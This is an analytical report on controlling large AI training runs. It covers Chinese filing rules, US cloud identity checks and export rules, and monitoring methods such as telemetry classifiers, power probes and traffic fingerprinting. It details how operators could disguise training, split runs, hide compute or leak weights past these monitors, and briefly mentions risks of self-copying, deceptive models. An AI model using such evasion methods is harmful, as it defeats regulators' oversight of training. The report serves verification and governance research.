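If a company lies in an algorithm filing, Article 33 of the 2022 recommendation rules lets officials cancel the filing and, in serious cases, fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The fine is negligible compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a cluster costs. Losing access to the Chinese market would hurt a commercial developer far more.

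China has also applied criminal law to AI providers, though over content. An appeal court heard a case that Merits & Tree described in January 2026 as the country's first in which an AI service provider was sentenced over pornographic material. No published Chinese case appears to involve a penalty for training a model.

### Can filing control a training run?

If the lab running the undeclared job in the first test case were Chinese, it would not have to file anything with the CAC when it started or finished the run. It would have to file only if it later wanted to offer the model to the Chinese public, and by the time officials examined the service, the weights would already exist.

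Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The earlier draft covered both "developing" and using AI products to serve the public, but Han Kun's *Comparison of the Interim Measures with the Draft for Comment* (2023) shows that the final text removed development from that clause. Duan, Cai and Jin wrote in *Balance and Development* (2023) that the exemption greatly reduced the burden on developers at the research stage and reassured companies that wanted to use AI internally.

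The exemption is a large gap for anyone trying to control training. A lab could use an unfiled model to write its own software or conduct research, or sell access only to customers abroad. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while waiting for approval at home. The filing duty does not depend on where the chips are, so a Chinese firm that rents computing capacity in another country has to file only if it offers the resulting service to the public in China.

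The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that only about 45 percent of them had successfully filed. Bit Wise cautions that the rest had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them.

Compute plays almost no part in the published rules. Neither the Interim Measures nor the 2025 standard sets a compute threshold, and the standard's requirements do not cover FLOP, the number of chips or the length of a training run. A 2024 technical document included a supply-chain security assessment of the hardware behind a model, as CSET noted in its translation, but the 2025 standard's requirements do not. Officials may ask for more than the published documents require, possibly including details of computing resources, but no published rule makes approval depend on those details.

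They could make a rough estimate anyway. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a provider under inspection must explain the source, scale and type of its training data. A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. For a design that activates only part of the network for each token, the calculation uses only the active parameters. It also leaves out later reinforcement learning, which can add a lot, so the estimate is better for spotting an implausible declaration than for proving that a run crossed a threshold.

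An inspector could complete the standard's data tests correctly without learning how large the training run was. An inspector who checks 4,000 random items can estimate the share of unacceptable content to within about 0.6 percentage points when the true share is 4 percent. The precision is practically the same whether the developer trained on a billion items or a trillion.

Filing creates records that could later help an investigator. Developers must document their data checks, their safety tuning during training and their searches for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. They must also separate the systems that train models from those that serve users. This is meant to prevent data leaks, but clear separation could also make it easier to find where training takes place. However, the standard allows separation by software, so training and user services can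 still share servers.

### Who controls whom, and over what

Researchers have disagreed about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law quoted by Bit Wise, reported that lawyers had observed many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a license before launch. By contrast, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security, which made the process "more like a licensing regime".

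The interviews support Sheehan's account of generative AI filing over Zhang's. An official who can demand repeated changes to a model and faces no apparent deadline for approving it has much of the power of a licensing authority, whatever the procedure is called. Zhang's description better fits algorithm filing and also resembles the registration now available to apps that call a filed model.

It is much less certain whether the CAC uses this power to look for dangerous capabilities. There is no official account of what it tests, but every insider Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be the priority. The 2024 technical document advised developers to watch for long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help create malware and biological or chemical weapons. It gave no details on how. The draft national standard removed the passage, and none of the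 31 risks in the final version specifically covers those capabilities.

A model could therefore pass the published tests while being very good at finding security flaws in software. The question banks measure whether it gives acceptable answers, not what it could do for a skilled user who has removed its restrictions. Bit Wise notes that even on content, the draft standard did not require developers to try to trick their models into breaking the rules.

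There is still a good case that the filing system gives the CAC real leverage, because the agency already has access to models before release, a national network of offices and a way to delay products. It could add a capability test or a compute declaration to its existing procedure, whereas many other governments would have to create one. But it has this leverage only over developers that want to serve the Chinese public. To control training, the government would have to require developers to file earlier and end the exemption for research and internal use.

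### Changes since 2025

Labeling rules that took effect in September 2025 require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. App stores also have to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI, and check their labeling documents. These rules make unfiled services easier to notice once they reach the market, but the labels don't identify the training run behind a model.

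The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision of AI. It also raises the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity violations to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Because the Interim Measures refer to that law for penalties, some AI service providers now face larger fines. The amendment also promotes building computing infrastructure, and it does not require developers to get permission to train a model.

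China still had no national law devoted to AI in November 2026, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). On November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more closely and disclose security risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Phoenix's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under looser rules.

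A life-cycle standard could cover training, but would not necessarily do so. When the CAC and four other departments issued rules for humanlike AI companions in April 2026, they listed the life-cycle stages as the deployment, operation, upgrading and termination of a service, according to gmt8press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). Wang did mention computing power, but as something the planned legislation would help develop.

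## Identity checks and reporting by cloud providers

China's regulator tests a model when its developer wants to launch it, but a cloud provider deals with the developer much earlier, before the developer uses any rented chips. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule makes use of this early contact by requiring the provider to verify who its customers are and report some of them to the government. Banks have followed such rules for decades. As of December 2026, the United States has no general KYC rule for cloud computing. It has an unfinished proposal from 2024 and a new export rule aimed at customers from China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

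### What a provider already knows

Cloud providers already have the information they need for billing: a customer's claimed identity and payment details, the number and type of chips it rented, and how long it rented them. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data.

Those billing records are enough to rule out most customers. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 16-bit numbers needs at least 28 million H100-hours, and about 70 million at 40 percent utilization, so a customer billed for 5 million can't have trained a model that large on that account. A customer billed for 80 million could have trained one or could have been running a chatbot, and telling which requires signals from the chips or the network.

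The calculation applies to one account at a time. In the split rental, each of the five affiliates uses about 14 million chip-hours, half the minimum for a 10^26 run. The provider would have to know that the five belong together, and identity checks are meant to reveal this.

### The proposal of January 2024

The 2024 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* would have covered American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. It was based on a January 2021 executive order concerning foreign hackers who rent American servers, and on Executive Order 14110, which added reports on AI training.

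Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment source, email address and telephone number, and verify the customer's identity from documents or other evidence. It would also have had to record the IP addresses the customer logged in from. The same checks would have applied to beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25 percent of a customer or substantially control it. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used, and certify their programs to the department every year.

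A separate section on training would have given providers 15 days to report a foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal set no FLOP threshold for these reports and left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules. In their certifications, providers would also have had to describe the tools they use to detect such training runs.

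Foreign resellers, which buy American cloud capacity and sell it on, would have needed their own identification programs. An American provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix its problems would have had 30 days to end the relationship. The Secretary of Commerce could also have ordered providers to bar or restrict named customers, or customers from a particular country, if there were reasonable grounds to conclude that they were using American infrastructure for cyberattacks. Training a large model without permission would not alone have been grounds for such an order.

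The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the proposal. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he removed the basis for the training reports but left in place the 2021 order on which the identity checks are based.

Even if finalized, the proposal would not have covered American labs, because it did not apply to accounts where the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required operators of very large clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

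### Offshore renting and the November 2026 rule

Export controls long applied to chips but not to their use over a network. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in another country.

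Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. One of its stated aims is to keep companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. The rule calls AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order requires the term, so it is not limited to superhuman systems. As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Comments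 are open until January 19, 2027.

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data center anywhere outside the United States that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS will review applications case by case.

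Under the rule, BIS still controls the hardware, but the license requirement now depends on who will use it remotely. Wiley notes that the rule does not entirely reverse the agency's older position on cloud access. Some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), overstate the rule's legal scope by describing it as treating remote access itself as an export.

The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data center can need a license when it switches from a permitted use to serving these customers above the threshold, even if its operator had no part in the original export. The rule still covers chips that are built into a foreign-made server.

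In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. Data centers and chip exporters also have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A chip seller therefore now has to consider who will rent the machines as well as which data center is buying from it.

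Data centers that served such customers above the threshold before the rule's publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which threatens their supply of new chips but does not immediately shut down the ones they have. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may dispute their liability for past service.

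A second provision requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these five countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt as long as exporters meet the reporting requirements. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. The reports could help officials map where American companies keep their chips abroad, but they don't cover training runs.

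### How much computing is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of chip speed. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,824.

The threshold is a total TPP of 12,000,000, and each H100 has a TPP of 15,824. A data center can therefore give Chinese customers access to up to 758 H100s without a license under § 744.24. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is 333 of those.

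At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They would need 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the upper EU threshold, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company that stays below the limit at one data center could still use 10^24 FLOP to train a model there in 39 days, but it couldn't compete at the frontier.

The limit is therefore stricter than earlier American rules. The reporting rule BIS proposed under President Biden had a speed threshold about 130 times as high. The November speed threshold falls between the facility licensing thresholds in the treaty proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre.

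However, the rule's threshold is based on computing speed, not total compute. A customer can rent 700 H100s for years without crossing it, but would cross it by renting 1,000 for an afternoon. To enforce a limit on total FLOP, a regulator would also need the number of hours, which providers have on their invoices.

A customer might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several data centers. The rule addresses this by counting chips together across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings that one operator runs as a single cloud region would probably qualify. It is less clear whether two competing providers become linked when a customer connects its own rented machines across them. Morrison Foerster considers the limit and the method of counting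 chips toward it key issues for public comments.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. That exemption depends on how the chips are used, so an identity check can't confirm it. A Chinese shopping company may have a good reason to rent 5,000 chips for recommendations, but it could also use them to train a language model at night.

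### Other controls on remote use

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS directly control foreign persons' use of export-controlled items over a network, including through a cloud service. The House passed it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. The November rule achieves part of the bill's purpose by regulating the chips in the data center, so the bill would matter most if a court rejected that approach or if BIS wanted to control rentals from data centers inside the United States.

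American export policy already includes one know-your-customer (KYC) requirement, in a rule on chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one condition for these exports is that the buyer have KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. Because these procedures are meant to keep other parties from using the chips, a buyer could meet the condition and still train any model it wanted.

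| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Customers covered | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Not finalized | Foreign customers of US providers and their resellers | Opening an account; training a large model |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Any customer of a very large cluster | Renting enough compute to train a covered model |
| BIS rule, § 744.24 | In force | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Group D:5 | Access above 12,000,000 TPP |
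| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Foreign persons | Left to later BIS rules |

No measure in force would require a cloud provider to report an American lab that rents 100,000 chips in Texas for an unauthorized run.

### Affiliates, foreign clouds and private clusters

A Chinese company gains little by renting through an openly owned subsidiary in Singapore, because the November rule is based on who the ultimate parent is. A similar rule for chip purchases dates from November 2023, but its enforcement became uncertain after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule in May 2025. Tom's Hardware described a report that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had used this uncertainty to acquire hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026),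 issued on May 31, confirmed that such purchases still need a license, but it did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using the chips they already had.

Hidden ownership is harder to detect, because a shell company with nominee directors can show a provider genuine documents without revealing who pays for it. The ownership test in the 2024 proposal doesn't cover investors below 25 percent unless they exercise substantial control. The November rule's test of headquarters and ultimate parent has no percentage threshold, but it still depends on what the provider learns or deliberately ignores. A customer using a false structure has to maintain it for as long as it rents, and a provider that asks where $28 million came from is more likely to expose it than one that checks only a passport and a company certificate.

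The 2024 proposal had a large gap because it covered foreign resellers of American cloud services but not foreign companies renting out their own machines. The November rule closes much of that gap because it applies to American technology in any overseas data center. To enforce it, BIS would still need evidence from countries where it may have no power to search, and the rule would not cover providers using chips made without controlled American technology. Officials have some leverage over uncooperative governments, since countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls under the rule.

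Identity checks by cloud providers can't catch developers that own their chips, such as the lab in the undeclared job and the operator of the hidden facility. A company that expects a KYC rule to expose it can buy a cluster instead, but 100,000 H100s would cost $5 billion at the roughly $50,000 per installed chip that Rahman assumed. Renting them for a 29-day run costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most organizations that can afford the rental can't afford the purchase, so the rule has some effect even when it detects nobody.

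The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond to the November rule by training in China and serving users from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. If training moves to those chips, foreign cloud providers will have fewer records of it.

### Can providers spot a divided run?

An American company that split a rental among affiliates would face no identity rule today. If a new law required providers to report all large customers, including domestic ones, officials would have to work out which accounts belonged to the same run. Seferis and Fist proposed a way to detect split runs in a paper for AAAI 2026, an artificial intelligence conference. They call the practice compute structuring, after the term for splitting bank deposits, and think it can probably be detected.

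The number of false matches depends heavily on how many accounts officials compare. Comparing every pair among 10,000 cloud accounts takes about 50 million checks. If a test based on matching schedules, payment sources and software wrongly linked two unrelated accounts once in a million comparisons, it would produce about 50 false matches, while the five affiliates in the split rental form only ten true pairs. If only 300 accounts used more than 1,000 H100s, comparing those would take 44,850 checks and produce an expected 0.04 false matches.

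Training runs split across accounts are easier to find at the frontier than among ordinary cloud users because larger runs need more accounts. For example, to stay below 1,000 chips per account, someone using 100,000 chips would need more than 100 accounts. Each would need a plausible owner and a source of money, and any of them might raise suspicion.

Sites that train a model together also have to exchange a great deal of data, because a model with 1 trillion weights stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 2 terabytes. Encryption hides the contents of these exchanges but not their volume, so a provider could notice two seemingly unrelated customers sending each other terabytes at regular intervals. Newer training methods can make the exchanges less frequent.

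Such comparisons work only if someone can see all the accounts. A single provider can search its own records, but a customer that divides its rental among five providers may look ordinary to each. To detect this, officials would need a common reporting format and the power to combine records, and they would still miss accounts at any foreign provider that did not take part. The comparisons also have to allow for innocent matches, since university groups often run the same open-source software and many companies start large jobs when a new type of chip becomes available.

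Even a correct match is only a reason to investigate, because affiliates with a common parent may be training five separate models.

### Why would a provider look?

Cloud companies earn money from the customers they would have to report, which may discourage them from reporting. A 2025 RAND study applied game theory to monitoring by providers.

Suppose a developer values a completed unauthorized run at $500 million, and detection would stop the run and bring a fine. The developer gains on average unless the chance of detection exceeds

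value of the run ÷ (value of the run + fine).

To deter a developer, the chance of detection would have to be 99.8 percent with a $1 million fine, 50 percent with a $500 million fine, and 10 percent with a $4.5 billion fine. Identity checks that miss half of all customers with false identities could therefore deter a developer facing a very large penalty, but would hardly affect one facing the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

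The five affiliates pay the provider $140 million for the split rental. If 30 percent of that is profit, a provider that turns them away loses $42 million. If officials have a 10 percent chance of catching a provider that knowingly accepts the rental, the fine must exceed $420 million to make refusal the cheaper choice. However, a severe penalty for developers can make providers less careful, because providers that expect few violations will see checking for them as a waste of money.

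Requiring providers to report, but not to refuse service, avoids most of this conflict because they can keep the customer. The 2024 proposal generally worked this way for training runs. The November rule is harsher, since a data center without a license may have to give up the customer or its future chip supply. This gives operators a stronger reason to check ownership, but also a stronger reason to avoid finding problems, which is why the broad definition of knowledge matters.

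### Privacy and cost

The privacy objection is strongest against the 2024 proposal, which set no minimum account size for identity checks. A foreign student opening a free trial account would have had to provide much the same information as a company renting thousands of chips. Providers would have had to store payment details and login addresses for years, and those records would be valuable to hackers. Customers might also worry that officials could learn their business plans from how they use computing power.

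The proposal required encryption or other safeguards and limited who could see the records, but a size threshold would solve more of the problem. A rule that applied only to customers renting at least 1,000 H100s would exempt nearly all individuals and small companies. At that scale, a customer already signs a contract and pays about $1.4 million a month at $2 per chip-hour, so giving the provider verified ownership documents is a small additional burden. Officials could also use billing records alone until they needed proof of a particular training run.

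The November rule's costs are harder to dismiss. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis also reports that Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. Legitimate local customers may lose capacity along with the Chinese companies that the rule targets.

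Most of these losses, however, come from requiring licenses rather than from checking identities. A reporting rule for large customers would let chip shipments and rentals continue while officials examined the records. It would protect less well than licensing against a hostile foreign company, which could finish its training run before anyone acted on the report. The trade-off is better for a domestic law against unauthorized training, because courts can enforce it against both the provider and the customer, and the provider can cut off access within minutes.

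Enforcement also depends on the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which may not have wanted the November rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by TechSpot, took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted publishing it "to the bitter end". BIS must still process the license applications, and the February deadline gives it three months to decide which existing data centers can keep their Chinese customers.

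## Telling a training run apart from other computing

Invoices and ownership documents show who used which chips and for how long, but not what the chips computed. An inspector could find out by reading the developer's code, data and weights, but these are the developer's most valuable trade secrets, and a regulator that collected them would become a target for thieves. Workload classification is an attempt to infer the type of job without this access, using side effects such as power use, network traffic and chip activity.

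### The pulse of a training run

In each training step, every chip runs the model forward on some data, then backward to work out how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results and update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so processing a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation in training as in ordinary use.

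In a training run, every chip must wait for the slowest one before starting the next step, so the whole cluster works and pauses together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power falling by roughly 30 percent while the chips exchange data.

A cluster that serves users has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the servers are constantly starting and finishing them. The servers also need to exchange little data with each other. For a model with 671 billion weights, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that each server sends and receives about 10^11 bytes per second in training, while a group of 72 chips serving users needs only about 10^6. Scientific simulations vary more, and some repeat a regular cycle that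 looks like training on a power meter.

Outsiders can't observe most of this. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the distinctive traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, so a regulator needs access to the building, the chips or the operator's records.

### Nine signals and five rounds of disguise

The largest test of workload classification so far used measurements that Nvidia chips already report. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine signals once a second: power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, chip and memory utilization, the amount of memory in use, and data flowing in and out. They made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from laptop graphics cards to Nvidia's B200, and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else.

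One classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, catching 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other work. It needed patterns over time because a snapshot of how a chip balances arithmetic against memory use cannot reliably distinguish training from other work. On that measure, 101 of 286 non-training setups fell within the range typical of training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and retraining the classifier on the disguises. The early disguises worked well, and the original classifier caught as few as 6 percent of the jobs using one first-round method. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. The more important test is a disguise it has never seen. Detection of these averaged 95.2 percent when the evaders didn't know how the classifier worked, but fell to between 43 and 87 percent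 when they had studied its internals.

The classifier did better on jobs spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6 percent of each kind of disguised training. This is encouraging because frontier runs use thousands of chips, but the tests used at most eight.

A larger problem is that the operator's own software reads the signals, so a lab that owns its data center could report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. The method could still help a cloud provider check whether the accounts in a split rental are training, because the provider controls the underlying machine and a customer can't easily tamper with the signals.

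### Thirty-one false alarms for every real one

A false-positive rate of 3 percent sounds low, but unauthorized runs should be rare. Suppose a regulator checks 5,000 clusters whose owners have declared that they do no training, and five of them are lying. At the published error rates, one check of each cluster produces:

- 5 × 0.989 ≈ 4.9 real alarms;
- 4,995 × 0.0306 ≈ 153 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 32 is real. The classifier processes 30 seconds at a time, so running it all day on the 5,000 clusters would produce about 440,000 false alarms.

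The regulator could require several positive checks before acting, which would remove random errors but not persistent ones. If all errors were independent, requiring three positive checks in a row would cut the expected number of false alarms from 153 to 0.14 and still catch 4.8 of the five liars. The actual errors are not independent, because a lawful job that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it five minutes later, and someone has to investigate such cases.

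The calculation also assumes that any training at these sites is forbidden. Most training at a frontier lab is lawful, so even a perfect classifier would constantly flag lawful runs. To find the undeclared job in the first test case, the regulator has to compare the chips' activity with the lab's declared plans.

### Sensors the operator doesn't control

A regulator that doesn't trust the data reported by the chips can measure their electricity use externally. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

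The researchers also tested four ways of making training look like serving. For each one, they trained a classifier on the other three and tested it on the one it had not seen. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of jobs using three of the methods, but only 48 to 88 percent of those using the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the brief power dip when weights change raised the detection rate for the fourth method to at least 98 percent. In the examples they published, disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A 29-day run would then take between 40 and 94 days, leaving more time for every other method to detect it.

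In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to check whether the current matches the work that the operator declared. The regulator first records the chip's current during each permitted job, then flags anything that looks different, so the method needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

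That rate is still far too high for a regulator to act on individual alarms in a large data center. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 had its own monitor with the same error rate, the regulator would get about 270,000 false alarms a day. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm in 8.8 hours, but even a rate a thousand times lower would produce 270 a day. A practical system would have to look for alarms on many chips at once.

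Kimpson also showed that a classifier can transfer badly to new conditions. One version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier labeled every recording of his model processing users' prompts as training. His own method has a more dangerous weakness, because if the operator secretly trains while the regulator records the permitted jobs, the monitor will treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Someone therefore has to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training jobs.

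A single meter for the whole facility would be much easier to install than 100,000 probes. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter taking at least two readings per second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Combining a full day of readings cut false alarms to about 0.1 percent per facility, or roughly five among the 5,000 clusters above. With the best disguise they found, 13 percent of runs went undetected. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

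These figures come from a simulated data center. Operators may install batteries to smooth a facility's demand on the electricity grid, and those batteries could also hide the pulse. The regulator would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or one on the batteries themselves, because they would have to charge and discharge in time with the pulse to hide it.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place, which matters for any rule based on total FLOP. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that an operator of A100 chips could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's maximum capacity without drawing a suspicious amount of energy. If the regulator could re-run the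 declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent.

If those fractions held for 100,000 H100s over 29 days, 41 percent would be about 10^26 operations, enough for the whole undeclared run in the first test case. Even 5.9 percent would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the upper EU threshold.

### Checking a run by repeating parts of it

Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers prove what they trained. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the piece of the model in the chip's memory and compute a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The chip would store the hash for inspectors, and the developer would keep the copy, along with a transcript of the run's training data, settings and intermediate weights.

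Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes stored on them and ask for the matching transcripts. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so they would repeat selected segments and check that each one leads from one saved set of weights to the next. A false transcript should fail this test. Inspectors could learn from a genuine transcript how much compute the run used, and they could do the checks on secure machines that don't reveal the data to them.

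Larger runs take fewer inspections to catch. Shavit's figures imply that an owner of 100,000 chips would need about 770 chip inspections a year to give inspectors a 90 percent chance of catching a run that reaches twice a limit of roughly 10^25 FLOP. With a limit slightly above 10^26, about 60 would be enough. Covering 10 million chips worldwide at the lower limit would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. However, inspectors might catch a run as late as 30 days after it ended, so this schedule is better for punishing violations than for stopping them.

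Developers would need storage for the snapshots and would lose some training time. Shavit assumed one snapshot per chip every ten days, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would take one every 8.6 seconds on average. If each snapshot stopped the entire run for one second, the cluster would lose more than a tenth of its time, so the copying would have to be very fast or happen without stopping the other chips.

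The design also needs chips that resist tampering and a way to decide which jobs must produce snapshots. Shavit had no straightforward solution to the second problem and proposed exempting some chips at first. Better workload classification would help, because it could show inspectors which exempted chips appear to be used for training.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead proposes making an operator account for all of a data center's outside traffic. A device on every external connection would hash the data passing through and send only the hashes to the regulator, while the operator would store the data. The regulator could later choose records at random, and the operator would have to reproduce them in a separate secure facility by running the declared model on the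 same inputs.

Random sampling makes this affordable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding one, however much traffic there is.

The device would also change the timing of data packets and overwrite unused fields, since an operator could hide messages in either. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Once the device is running, the operator would mainly have to pay for storing the traffic and accept a small delay in each response.

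This design aims to keep the results of secret work from leaving the building. A lab could still train a model and use it on site. Some data could also leak out through slight variations in a model's answers, because repeated runs don't always give identical output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way in the worst case, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the researchers cite recent systems that come close.

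### Slowing the links between chips

A regulator could also make large-scale training impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips exchange data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on four A100 chips in two servers. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes per second sent when answering text requests. They chose a limit of 1 megabyte per second. Among the serving jobs, image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second.

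They also tried a training method designed for slow connections, in which the servers exchange updates only once every 500 steps. It reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still well above the limit. At 1 megabyte per second, exchanging the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model just once would take 23 days.

The limit would need adjusting for real data centers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy group of 72 modern chips needs about 1.4 megabytes per second just to serve users, and loading a model onto the chips requires a temporary exception. Their software took little effort to build, but an operator could easily falsify its reports, so a serious version would need separate hardware. The limit also wouldn't prevent training that fits inside one group of chips.

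The main drawback for an operator is that the limited chips can no longer train large models, even lawfully. The method therefore suits a data center that declares it only runs models for users, but not a lab's main training cluster.

| Method | Status in December 2026 | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using chips' own signals | Tested on up to eight chips at once | Very little |
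| Current probe on each chip | Tested on one chip | Physical access for the regulator |
| Facility power meter | Simulated | Very little |
| Weight snapshots and partial re-runs | Design | Pauses, storage and inspections |
| Recording of outside traffic | Design; others have prototyped network taps | Storage and small delays |
| Bandwidth limits | Prototyped on four chips | No large-scale training on those chips |

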